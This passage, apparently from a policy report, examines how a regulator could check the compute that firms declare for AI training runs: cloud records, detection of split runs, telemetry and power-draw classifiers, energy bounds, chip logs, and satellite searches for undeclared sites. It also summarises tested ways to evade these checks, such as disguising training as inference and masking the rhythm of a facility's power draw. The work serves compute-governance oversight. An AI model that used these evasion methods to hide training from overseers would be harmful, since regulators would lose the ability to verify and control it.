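An upper bound works better for clearing firms than for catching them. If a customer rented too little capacity to reach 10^25 FLOP even at peak speed, it can't have crossed the threshold on those chips. The records would also expose a firm that declared 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP after using 5 × 10^26, because it would have to explain how else it used 100,000 chips for nearly five months.

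A cloud invoice is good evidence because someone other than the developer wrote it, but auditors have the least access to such outside records for some of the firms with the most compute. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud invoice to check. Meta, for example, announced the purchase of 350,000 H100s, enough for more than 20 clusters like the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B. If the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, the records exist but come from the party under suspicion.

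About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to figures that Erben and colleagues cite, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get help from countries such as the United States. As a substitute, they suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for data that supports their declared figures. This would help honest firms, but an auditor couldn't infer much from a refusal unless most developers took part.

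*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests auditing the cloud companies as well. The paper is written for the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips, and looks for methods the bureau could introduce within about a year. One is a "compute provisioning audit", which examines how much computing capacity a cloud company has supplied to its customers.

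They rate these audits as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive. They give a low rating to checking a customer's declared use against its line of business, and a high one to visiting a data centre and inspecting the chips. The Bureau, the exporting company or an accredited outside auditor could conduct the audits, but no accreditation system exists yet, and the Bureau is short of money and modern technology.

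An audit of this kind would address one weakness of cloud records, the cloud company's commercial interest in protecting its customers. It would still measure the capacity a customer received, so the result would be another upper bound. US export rules also don't yet regulate cloud access to chips. Because the audits would serve American export controls, the AI Office would need an agreement with Washington to see the results.

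### Adding up the parts of a split run

Cloud records become more useful when a firm has split a run, because an auditor can add the parts together. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, work out how this could be done. They begin with five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- These companies can record the chips, duration, network traffic and energy use of each job without looking at the customer's code or data.
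- They can identify their customers.
- They report large jobs and the customers behind them to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

Cloud companies already collect most of the technical data and some identity data. The main gap is that they don't report it to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist think such reporting would be technically easy but politically hard, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

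Their method has two parts. The first is a workload test that classifies individual jobs. Any job the customer declares as training counts as training. For other jobs, the test compares three measurements with preset limits: the total number of operations, the operations per second and the bandwidth between machines. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as potential training. They deliberately set the limit on operations low, suggesting 10^24 for a law with a threshold of 10^26. The same ratio gives 10^23 for the EU threshold of 10^25.

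Seferis and Fist argue that disguise doesn't help much against this test, because a firm can add fake internet traffic to make training look like inference but can't do the training with fewer operations. The argument is convincing for the operation count but less so for bandwidth, because a firm can choose a training method that needs less of it.

The second part adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. The customer goes forward for inspection if the combined operations reach the legal threshold, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

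Suppose a customer splits a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP into five jobs of 3 × 10^24 and runs them in sequence on 7,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Each job takes about 12.5 days. The workload test flags all five because each is far above the limit of 10^23. The running total is 9 × 10^24 after three jobs and 1.2 × 10^25 after four, so the fourth job crosses the EU threshold. The method also covers jobs that are booked but not started, so a customer who booked all five at once would trigger an inspection before the first one began.

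If the customer instead runs the five jobs side by side, each has 1,400 chips and takes about 63 days. To train one model together, the jobs have to keep exchanging updates. If that traffic exceeds the limit, the auditor adds the jobs together and gets 1.5 × 10^25. If they exchange almost nothing, the method treats them as five separate models of 3 × 10^24 each, which would usually be right.

I think the speed limit makes the method a poor fit for the EU. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP in three years takes an average of about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which 270 H100s can deliver at 40% utilisation. Any customer that kept that many chips busy would qualify for inspection. Seferis and Fist put the cost of frontier training at around $100 million, and they accept false alarms because so few firms can pay that. But Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million. Far more customers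 can afford that, and probably far more than ten cloud companies can host it.

Seferis and Fist argue from their assumptions and ran no experiments, so they haven't tested either part of the method on a real cluster's records. They also point out that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. As a result, nobody knows how often the method would miss a split run or flag an innocent customer.

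#### Jobs under different names

The method adds up the jobs run under a single customer's identifier. If five companies with different names each ran one of the five jobs, it would produce five totals of 3 × 10^24, all below the threshold. The speed limit would still flag each job for inspection, but an inspector who looked at only one would find a training run of a legal size. The clue would be that the job started from another company's half-trained weights.

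To add such jobs together, the cloud companies would need to know that the five customers had the same owner. Seferis and Fist mention identity data that cloud companies already hold, such as names, billing addresses, payment cards and IP addresses. This data would connect a careless customer's accounts, but it would do little to connect companies set up to look unrelated.

Erben and colleagues describe stricter customer identification, modelled on the anti-money-laundering rules that banks follow. It would cover a customer's corporate structure, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it) and its reason for buying the compute. The US government planned something similar under Executive Order 14110, which required American cloud companies to identify and report foreign customers who were training highly capable models.

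Avellar and Grunewald propose adding software that searches corporate filings for concealed ownership. They rate such checks as medium in effectiveness and see them as a screen before a sale, which wouldn't reveal what the customer did later.

The cloud companies would then have to combine what they know. To protect privacy, Seferis and Fist suggest exchanging customer identifiers instead of legal names. That works only if every company gives the same owner the same identifier, so someone would have to run a shared register.

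### Training across distant sites

Seferis and Fist use data traffic to connect jobs that run at the same time. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own batch of text and shares its updates with the others after every step. The updates are about as large as the model, so developers put all the chips in one place and link them with very fast connections.

Low-communication training reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The best-known version is DiLoCo, which appeared in 2023. Seferis and Fist discuss experiments that used about 500 times less communication than usual, on models with at most a billion parameters. The experiments ran on four servers with eight H100s each.

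They give three reasons why this wouldn't defeat their method. For a frontier model, even a thousandth of the normal traffic is a lot of data, and a training run normally exchanges none with the outside world. The sites would also communicate at regular intervals, an easy pattern to recognise. And the experiments used about a thousandth of the hardware that frontier training needs. They admit that their method fails in one case, when the sites exchange almost nothing, for example because each trains one expert of a mixture-of-experts model and the developer combines them at the end.

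The argument about scale has since weakened. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reviews more recent work by other groups, including researchers at Google. A 2025 version of DiLoCo lets the sites keep training while they exchange updates. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, tolerates hardware failures and can mix different kinds of chip in one run. Developers have also used low-communication methods to train Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, more than 70 times as many as the largest model in the earlier experiments.

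Rahman's simulation, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, suggests that a developer could train above current thresholds across many small sites, at extra cost. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs, so, like Seferis and Fist's argument, it is not a demonstration. But it does cast doubt on their confident prediction that such training won't scale.

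Honest developers have reasons to spread a run across sites, so traffic between sites isn't proof of cheating either. Rahman cites a study of 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable, a network that would let a developer get round the limits of local power grids. An auditor who finds such traffic should check whether the firm's declared figure includes every site.

Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and a duty to register clusters above set levels of computing speed or memory. Forensic accounting looks the most useful of these for a split run on rented chips. A firm that spreads a run across several sites and customer names still has to pay for all the chips, and it needs more of them than it would at a single site.

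## Experiments on spotting undeclared training in a known data centre

Suppose the authority already knows Corvane has a cluster of 10,000 H100s. (The AI Act makes firms declare models, not clusters, so this would take a new law.) Corvane tells the authority that it used the chips for the past 100 days to serve users and run experiments. In fact, it used 7,000 of them for 50 of those days to train its undeclared model.

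The authority can check Corvane's list of jobs for enough missing time to hold a training run. It can also measure the chips while they work and infer from the readings whether they are training a model, which researchers call workload classification. Three research teams published experiments on this between June and October 2026, all using simulated data or no more than eight chips at a time.

### Adding up the declared work

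Compute accounting means adding up all the declared uses of a cluster and comparing the total with the cluster's capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how it might work between states. The operator keeps a register of what its chips do, lets a verifier check the register, and then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip for one hour) remain for a forbidden run.

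Corvane's 10,000 chips have 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. At 60% utilisation, the top of the normal range, an H100 performs about 2.1 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs at least 4.7 million chip-hours. Corvane's run took 8.4 million at 40%. This is what it declares, next to what happened:

| Use of the cluster | Declared (million chip-hours) | True (million chip-hours) |
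|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 14 | 7.6 |
| Experiments | 5 | 3 |
| Repairs and tests | 2 | 2 |
| Undeclared training | 0 | 8.4 |
| Unexplained | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

The declared column leaves 3 million chip-hours unexplained, which is too few for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so Corvane passes. It hid the run by claiming more time for its other jobs than they took.

Overstated hours are hard to recognise because honest clusters waste a lot of capacity. A service that keeps enough chips ready for its busiest hour leaves many of them idle at night. Software also performs redundant operations, such as repeating work after a hardware failure. Suppose Corvane's declared jobs need 10^25 operations and its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 5 × 10^24 could be ordinary waste or half of a run that crosses the threshold.

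An auditor can leave less room for undeclared training by re-running samples of the declared work. The operator gives the auditor enough detail to repeat a job in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the job was real. If a job declared at two hours finishes in one, the operator has to explain the other hour.

Random sampling works well here because 44% of the hours Corvane declared for users and experiments are false. If those hours consist of invented jobs of similar length to the real ones, an auditor who re-runs ten randomly chosen jobs has only a 0.3% chance of missing every false one. The biggest developers are the hardest to check this way. On a cluster ten times as large, the same run would account for about 4% of the declared hours, and the auditor would need 67 samples for a 95% chance of finding a false job.

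The drawback is that the verifier needs the code. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted data centre would be hard for rival states to set up, because they may treat their model code as a military secret. A European regulator dealing with a company has an easier task, since the Commission can already demand source code and weights when it evaluates a model. The regulator would still need its own chips and staff who could run the company's training software.

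Scher and Thiergart also describe how inspectors could avoid seeing the code by limiting what the cluster can do. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Text for users would still get through, but the updates that chips need to exchange during training would not. This takes only network equipment, cameras and visits, but it could also slow down legitimate services that handle images or video. Low-communication training, which has improved since 2024, makes the method less effective.

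### Readings from the chips

Scher and Thiergart doubted that anyone could reliably tell training from inference by a chip's power draw or network traffic. They worried that a determined state could disguise its training by slowing it down about 20%. The 2026 experiments tested how well such disguises work and how much they reduce training efficiency.

The best reason to expect a difference is that training does about three times as much work per token, because inference skips the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for this and other differences in the readings that Nvidia chips already produce. They recorded nine signals once a second:

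- how busy the processor and the memory were
- how much memory was in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- data sent and received over the chip's link to the rest of the machine

None of these signals exposes the model's weights or training data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip. The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine kinds of GPU (the chip used to train most AI models), from a laptop card to the data-centre chips that large developers use. The recordings covered training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that tells training from everything else, on 30-second stretches of data.

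The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It also recognised undisguised training almost perfectly on each of the nine GPU models when it had learned only from the other eight, so a regulator might not need a new classifier for every new chip.

Over five rounds, the researchers alternated between devising ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to catch them. This produced 20 families of evasion methods. Some changed how busy the chips looked or how much memory they used. Others imitated different kinds of work, mixed training with inference, or spread the work over several chips. In the last round, the evader could study the previous version of the classifier for weaknesses.

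| What the classifier faced | Share it identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Undisguised work of a kind it hadn't seen | 97.6% on average |
| Disguises, before it had learned from any | 0% to 100%, depending on the disguise |
| Disguises it had learned from | 100% |
| A family of disguises left out of its training | 59% to 100% |
| A new attack by an evader who had studied an earlier version | 43% to 87% |

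The 98.2% is an average over recordings that include many disguises also found in the classifier's training recordings. A real evader wouldn't give the regulator examples to train on, so the last two rows are a better guide to how the classifier would do against Corvane. The worst result in those rows may matter less than it seems, because the disguise that most often avoided detection hid small amounts of fine-tuning among a lot of inference and changed only a small part of the model's parameters. Training a large model from scratch requires changing all of them.

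Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of training that used several chips together, and argue that larger runs are harder to disguise because the chips have to exchange so much data. But they never tested more than eight chips in one machine, and Corvane's run would fill 875 such machines. Their evaders also used only standard training software, so nobody knows how well the classifier would detect training code written to deceive it.

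The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of recordings that weren't training. If Corvane were honest and used all 10,000 chips to serve users, the classifier would still flag about 300 of them in any half-minute. An authority would have to look for chips that stay flagged for hours or days, or raise the classifier's confidence threshold, which would make it miss more training.

The reliability of chip readings also depends on who collects them. If Corvane rents its chips, the cloud company can collect the readings itself, and Corvane can change only its own software. The classifier therefore complements cloud billing records, which show the hours used but not the type of work. If Corvane owns the chips, it controls the software that reports the readings and could send the authority readings recorded from a legitimate job while it trains.

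### A probe on the power cable

An authority can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring electricity with its own equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. It could identify training mainly because the chip briefly draws less power while updating the model's parameters, a step limited by how fast data moves in and out of memory.

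They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. For Corvane, that would stretch a 50-day run to between about 69 and 163 days. A firm might well accept the shorter delay to escape regulation. But a classifier trained on the other disguises still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, again a mix of fine-tuning and inference, 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

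These results come from one chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp don't claim to have tried every way of disguising training. Covering Corvane's cluster would take up to 10,000 probes, although inspectors could move a smaller number around at random.

Firms could also reasonably object to such sensitive probes. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even the text that users typed. An authority that installed fast probes would have to protect the recordings as carefully as the model itself.

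### The rhythm of a whole data centre

A meter on the building's power supply would be far cheaper than a probe on every chip, but slower and less revealing. During a large training run, the building's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle because the chips work in step. They all compute at once, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange their updates, when the draw falls by around 30%. The cycle repeats about once a second. Ordinary inference should show no such cycle, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and the chips process them in constantly changing groups.

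Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm. The rhythm is hard to detect because it drifts. Each training step can finish only when the slowest chip does, so an overheating chip or a congested cable can change the pace for hours. A test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

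Their detector allows for the drift. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece, and finds the strongest path through the pieces, with a penalty for every jump in frequency. Engineers developed this method, called Viterbi tracking, to follow faint signals in sonar. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of runs whose operator wasn't trying to hide them, at a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window.

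The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second smoothed out the beat in the power draw and cut detection to about a third, and an electricity bill would be too coarse to show the beat.

#### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of countermeasure, including irregular timing, changes to the shape of the power swings and mixing the run with other work. They tried each at several strengths, 46 settings in all, and the detector caught at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of them. The only countermeasure that hid most windows was extreme variation in the amount of work per training step. They tested two forms of it:

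| | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within a day | All, within six hours | 87% |
| Extra compute to train equally well | 267% | 93% |

A firm can hide its training in most windows and still get caught, because the authority can combine evidence across windows. Of the 288 five-minute windows in a day, an honest site would set off the detector in about three, while a site using the second form would set it off in about 78 on average. Kimpson and colleagues kept a running score across the windows and raised an alarm only when the total was very unlikely for an honest site. This brought the false-alarm rate down to about 0.1% per day-long run. However, about one in eight cheating runs was so well hidden that this test would never flag it, no matter how long the authority watched.

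The extra compute might deter more firms than the risk of detection does. With the second form, Corvane would need about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train the same model, and the run would take 96 days on the same chips. But this estimate comes from training a model with 30 million parameters on one chip, and Corvane's model is more than 6,000 times larger. Better-tuned training settings reduced the extra compute for the second form from 93% to 81%, so a well-funded lab could probably reduce it further.

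#### How far a simulation can be trusted

No one has tested the detector in a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from earlier work based on published measurements, since operators keep the power records of whole facilities private. They had to build their own model of inference power, based on how inference services schedule work, and haven't compared it with real recordings. If real inference power follows more regular patterns than the modelled power, the detector will raise more false alarms.

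The researchers' own tests suggest that the detector could mistake other loads for training. They simulated five loads that weren't training, including user requests that arrived at regular intervals and a chip's own power controller. Every version of the detector flagged each of the five in at least 97% of recordings. Large batches of offline inference could produce a similar regular pattern.

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up across many sites. An authority that watched 500 honest data centres and restarted the test every day would get a false alarm every second day. That might be manageable if an alarm led to a phone call and a request for records, but the authority couldn't treat each one as grounds for a raid.

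Corvane's easiest defence is that the law allows plenty of training. Under the EU threshold, a firm may fine-tune models and run small experiments all day, and each of these can produce a beat. The detector can disprove a claim that the cluster only serves users. If Corvane says that it also runs experiments, the authority has to ask how long each one lasted, and a beat that continues for 50 days would be hard to explain as a series of small tests.

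The authority must also be allowed to install the meter, protect it from tampering and put it in the right place. Data centres may fit batteries or other equipment that smooths their power draw, because large swings cause trouble for the electricity grid. A meter on the grid side of that equipment could miss the rhythm, so the meter has to go between the equipment and the chips. The AI Office can't inspect a model provider's premises and has no clear right to do any of this.

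### What a meter adds when a firm understates its run

A power meter could also help to check a declared figure, because the start and end of the rhythm in power draw show how long a run lasted. That would expose a gross understatement, but it would be of little help near the threshold while the utilisation is uncertain.

The rhythm could in principle give a better check. Each beat is roughly one training step, so 50 days at one beat a second comes to about 4.3 million steps. If the auditor multiplied this by the tokens per step in Corvane's settings, the result should match the token count Corvane declared. Corvane could still falsify the tokens per step, but its false settings and logs would then have to agree with a meter it didn't control.

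Total energy seems a more direct measure, since every operation uses some. In a companion paper, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work an energy reading can rule out. They found that it rules out surprisingly little, because the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers that the chip was multiplying. An auditor who doesn't know which end of the range applies has to allow for the higher figure. The limit on hidden work is then roughly:

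hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in idle power use) ÷ energy per hidden operation

The hidden operation that used the least energy took about 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation could leave enough unexplained energy for two hidden ones. Hidden work also takes chip time, so none can run on a chip that is fully busy with declared work. The worst case came when declared work filled about 42% of the chip's capacity.

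Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a share of what the chip could do at peak speed in the same period. The last column below applies those shares to Corvane's 10,000 H100s, which could perform 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed over 100 days. The real shares for an H100 may differ.

| What the auditor has besides the energy reading | Hidden work it can't rule out | On Corvane's cluster |
|---|---|---|
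| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 of capacity | 9.9 × 10^25 |
| Also re-runs the declared work and knows the chips' clock speed | 0.34 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| Also assumes that hidden work resembles two AI workloads they measured | 0.071 | 6.1 × 10^24 |
| Also knows that the chips never sat cold and unused | 0.059 | 5.0 × 10^24 |

Only the results in the last two rows would rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. The share in the first row can exceed the chip's capacity because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the chip is rated to process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Serious training would probably use 16-bit numbers, which lowers the first two shares to 0.66 and 0.23. On Corvane's cluster, a share of 0.23 would still allow about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work.

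These are upper limits, and a real cheat might not reach them. In a test on a real chip, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of its capacity without using more energy than an honest run could. That is enough to make an energy meter a poor check on its own.

Re-running the declared work helps much less if the auditor doesn't know the clock speed, which affects how much energy a chip uses per operation. The share then stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say nobody can yet verify a chip's clock speed from outside the operator's control. They also measured individual A100 chips using the chips' own energy counters, so readings from a meter on a building's power supply would be more uncertain.

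### Logs on the chip

A log inside the chip could give inspectors information that a power meter can't. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed such a system in the paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The chip's built-in software would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips came from runs the developer had declared.

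Inspectors would need to examine very few chips. Corvane trained on 7,000 of its 10,000 chips, so a random sample of five would include at least one with a fingerprint of the undeclared model 99.8% of the time. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to sample 42 to have a 95% chance of finding a run of the same size. The fingerprints would also help detect misreporting, since an auditor could check whether a "new version" of a model had started from the old one's weights.

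All of this depends on logs that the chip's owner can't alter. Rahman and Tajdari say that, even for their simple readings, a trustworthy monitoring program would have to read the chip's counters directly, without software in between that the operator could change. The chip would also have to sign its readings, so that nobody could replace them with old ones, and check at start-up that nobody had swapped the monitoring program for a more lenient one.

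In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought the quickest route was a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, both sealed in a case that destroys the chip if opened. They estimated that, with funding, one such design would take less than two years to develop and test, and that operators could then fit it to existing chips. Nearly two years later, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant ways to read a chip's counters, and monitoring software that can prove it is genuine, don't yet exist.

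## Finding an undeclared site

Meters and chip readings don't help at a site the authority doesn't know about. How hard such a site is to find depends mostly on its size.

### How large the site has to be

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^25 FLOP that takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, therefore needs:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2,900 chips

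A frontier-sized run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 145,000 chips for the same 100 days.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip including its share of the server's power. The research institute Epoch AI explains how it estimates the size of large AI data centres in *Methodology*, which adds 14% for networking and other computing equipment. Cooling and other losses then add 20% to 40% at peak. Epoch AI also estimates that building a data centre costs about $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment, including chips.

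The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year, or roughly four times over three years. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed, so the price of a site that does the same amount of computation falls about as fast as its power needs.

| Run lasting 100 days | Computing equipment | Whole site at peak | Cost to build |
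|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP on H100s | 4.3 MW | 5–6 MW | $160 million |
| 10^25 FLOP on chips three years newer | 1 MW | 1.3–1.5 MW | $40 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s | 215 MW | 260–300 MW | $8 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP on chips three years newer | 52 MW | 63–73 MW | $2 billion |

These figures are rough because the 1.6 is an average trend, and Epoch AI warns that real costs vary a lot with the hardware and the negotiated price. But the two runs differ by a factor of 50 whichever chips the firm uses. A run at the EU threshold fits in a small commercial building, while a frontier run needs as much electricity as a heavy industrial plant.

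Hiding even the small run is expensive. On H100s, a site built just for that run would cost more than 20 times the $7 million that Erben and colleagues estimate for 10^25 FLOP, though the firm could keep the chips and reuse them. Renting is far cheaper but leaves invoices with a cloud company.

### What satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how the chance of finding a data centre falls as the site gets smaller. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

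A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW. The evidence for that threshold is thin, since it comes from a single open-source program, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They concede that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. A domestic regulator would benefit from those methods only if an agency chose to share its findings.

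If the 10 MW limit is about right, satellites are a poor way to enforce the EU threshold. A 10 MW site using H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, and with newer chips it could perform nearly 10^26. Corvane's 7,000 H100s and their network would draw about 10 MW, right at the limit.

Koopmanschap and Barten express their limits in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's performance. I think this will mislead people as chips improve, because satellites detect a site's heat and equipment rather than its performance. A 10 MW site with newer chips would hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents, four times the number they call mostly detectable.

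They also assume at first that nobody is hiding the site. Without that assumption, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

#### How much outsiders can measure

Epoch AI's database is the best public test of what outsiders can learn about a site they have already found. Its researchers look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. They then count and measure the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. They divide that by an overhead factor to estimate the power of the computing equipment.

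Estimates of a data centre's capacity can be very accurate. Researchers counted seven cooling towers at a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. At the site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle and OpenAI use, six separate estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

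Estimating a site's power from its cooling equipment can also go badly wrong. When the researchers mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of its size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 200 MW is probably between 143 and 280 MW.

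The estimate of computing capacity is even less certain, because Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip type from what it knows of the owner's purchases. A mistake of one or two chip generations could distort the estimate more than the error in the power figure. Like a cloud invoice, the estimate also gives only an upper bound on the computing used for training.

Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a site either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangements for a particular building are often secret. The AI Office could find a large data centre this way without learning whose model it had trained.

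Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, although the share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and says that it can miss those under 100 MW. The 46% is also a poor guide to the chance of finding a deliberately hidden site, because the search usually starts from company announcements and news reports, and a firm hiding a site would not announce it.

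A regulator can look for undeclared sites by satellite without inspection powers. Images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are free, and anyone can buy sharper ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis already sells its own satellite-based tracking to companies. The AI Office could subscribe to it too.

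### Permits, power and purchases

Permits and other records can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Many local governments post these documents online, though availability varies, especially outside the United States. Epoch AI has also used building plans, a tax agreement and a grid operator's list of large new customers.

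Electricity records are useful because data centres, unlike most commercial buildings, use power at a steady rate day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten mention other customers with the same pattern: smelters, chemical plants, large hospitals and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A regulator could plausibly check every unexplained 200 MW customer in its own country, but not every unexplained 1 MW customer.

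The largest sites also need their own power lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, points out that public satellite images already show the lines to aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power. It suggests that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre.

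Tracing chip sales is the other obvious method, since a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, a million chips could do seven runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at once, or more than 300 runs at the EU threshold. Most of the remaining million probably belong to small firms that nobody has looked into.

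A firm can also hide a run on chips whose owner is known. Sales records identify the buyer, but they don't show where the chips are or what they were used for. Under the proposed treaty, governments would compare sales records with the clusters that owners had declared, and ask about any purchase with no matching cluster. The EU has neither sales records nor declarations of clusters.

Baker and colleagues would also question other suppliers, because a data centre contains many specialised components besides its chips. Suppliers sometimes volunteer information. The developer Crusoe gave the power capacity and number of chips at Abilene in its 2024 impact report, and the contractor Mortensen has described its work on a Meta data centre in Louisiana.

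A frontier-scale site should leave financial records. Few firms can fund a site costing $2 billion to $8 billion without lenders or investors, who will want to know what they are paying for. If a firm tells investors that it is training a model for sale but tells the AI Office that the same work is research, the Office could use the first statement against it. But a $40 million site might need only one round of private investment, and a private company may never publish anything about it.

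### The turbines in Memphis

In 2025, outsiders with cameras disproved a claim about Colossus, a supercomputer that Elon Musk's company xAI had announced in June 2024 it would build in Memphis, Tennessee. The site drew about 150 MW with 100,000 H100s, but in July 2024 the local grid could supply only 8 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s xAI allegedly uses 'illegal' generators to power Colossus supercomputer facility*. xAI brought in gas turbines to make up the difference.

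Residents noticed the turbines first. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented local groups, asked the county health department for the turbines' permits in August 2024, according to the timeline in its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The department had none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.

In April 2025 the centre published aerial photographs of 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that he had been in contact with xAI, that only 15 of the turbines were on, and that xAI was storing the others on the site (Taipei Times, 2025). The centre then had the site photographed with a thermal camera, and the images showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat.

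The figure of 15 came from the mayor, and xAI did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. The Southern Environmental Law Center describes him as speaking for the company, but I have seen no statement from xAI that repeats his number. When the centre gave notice of a lawsuit in June, xAI replied that its temporary units were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws" (Tabuchi, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI Company Faces Lawsuit Over Gas-Burning Turbines*).

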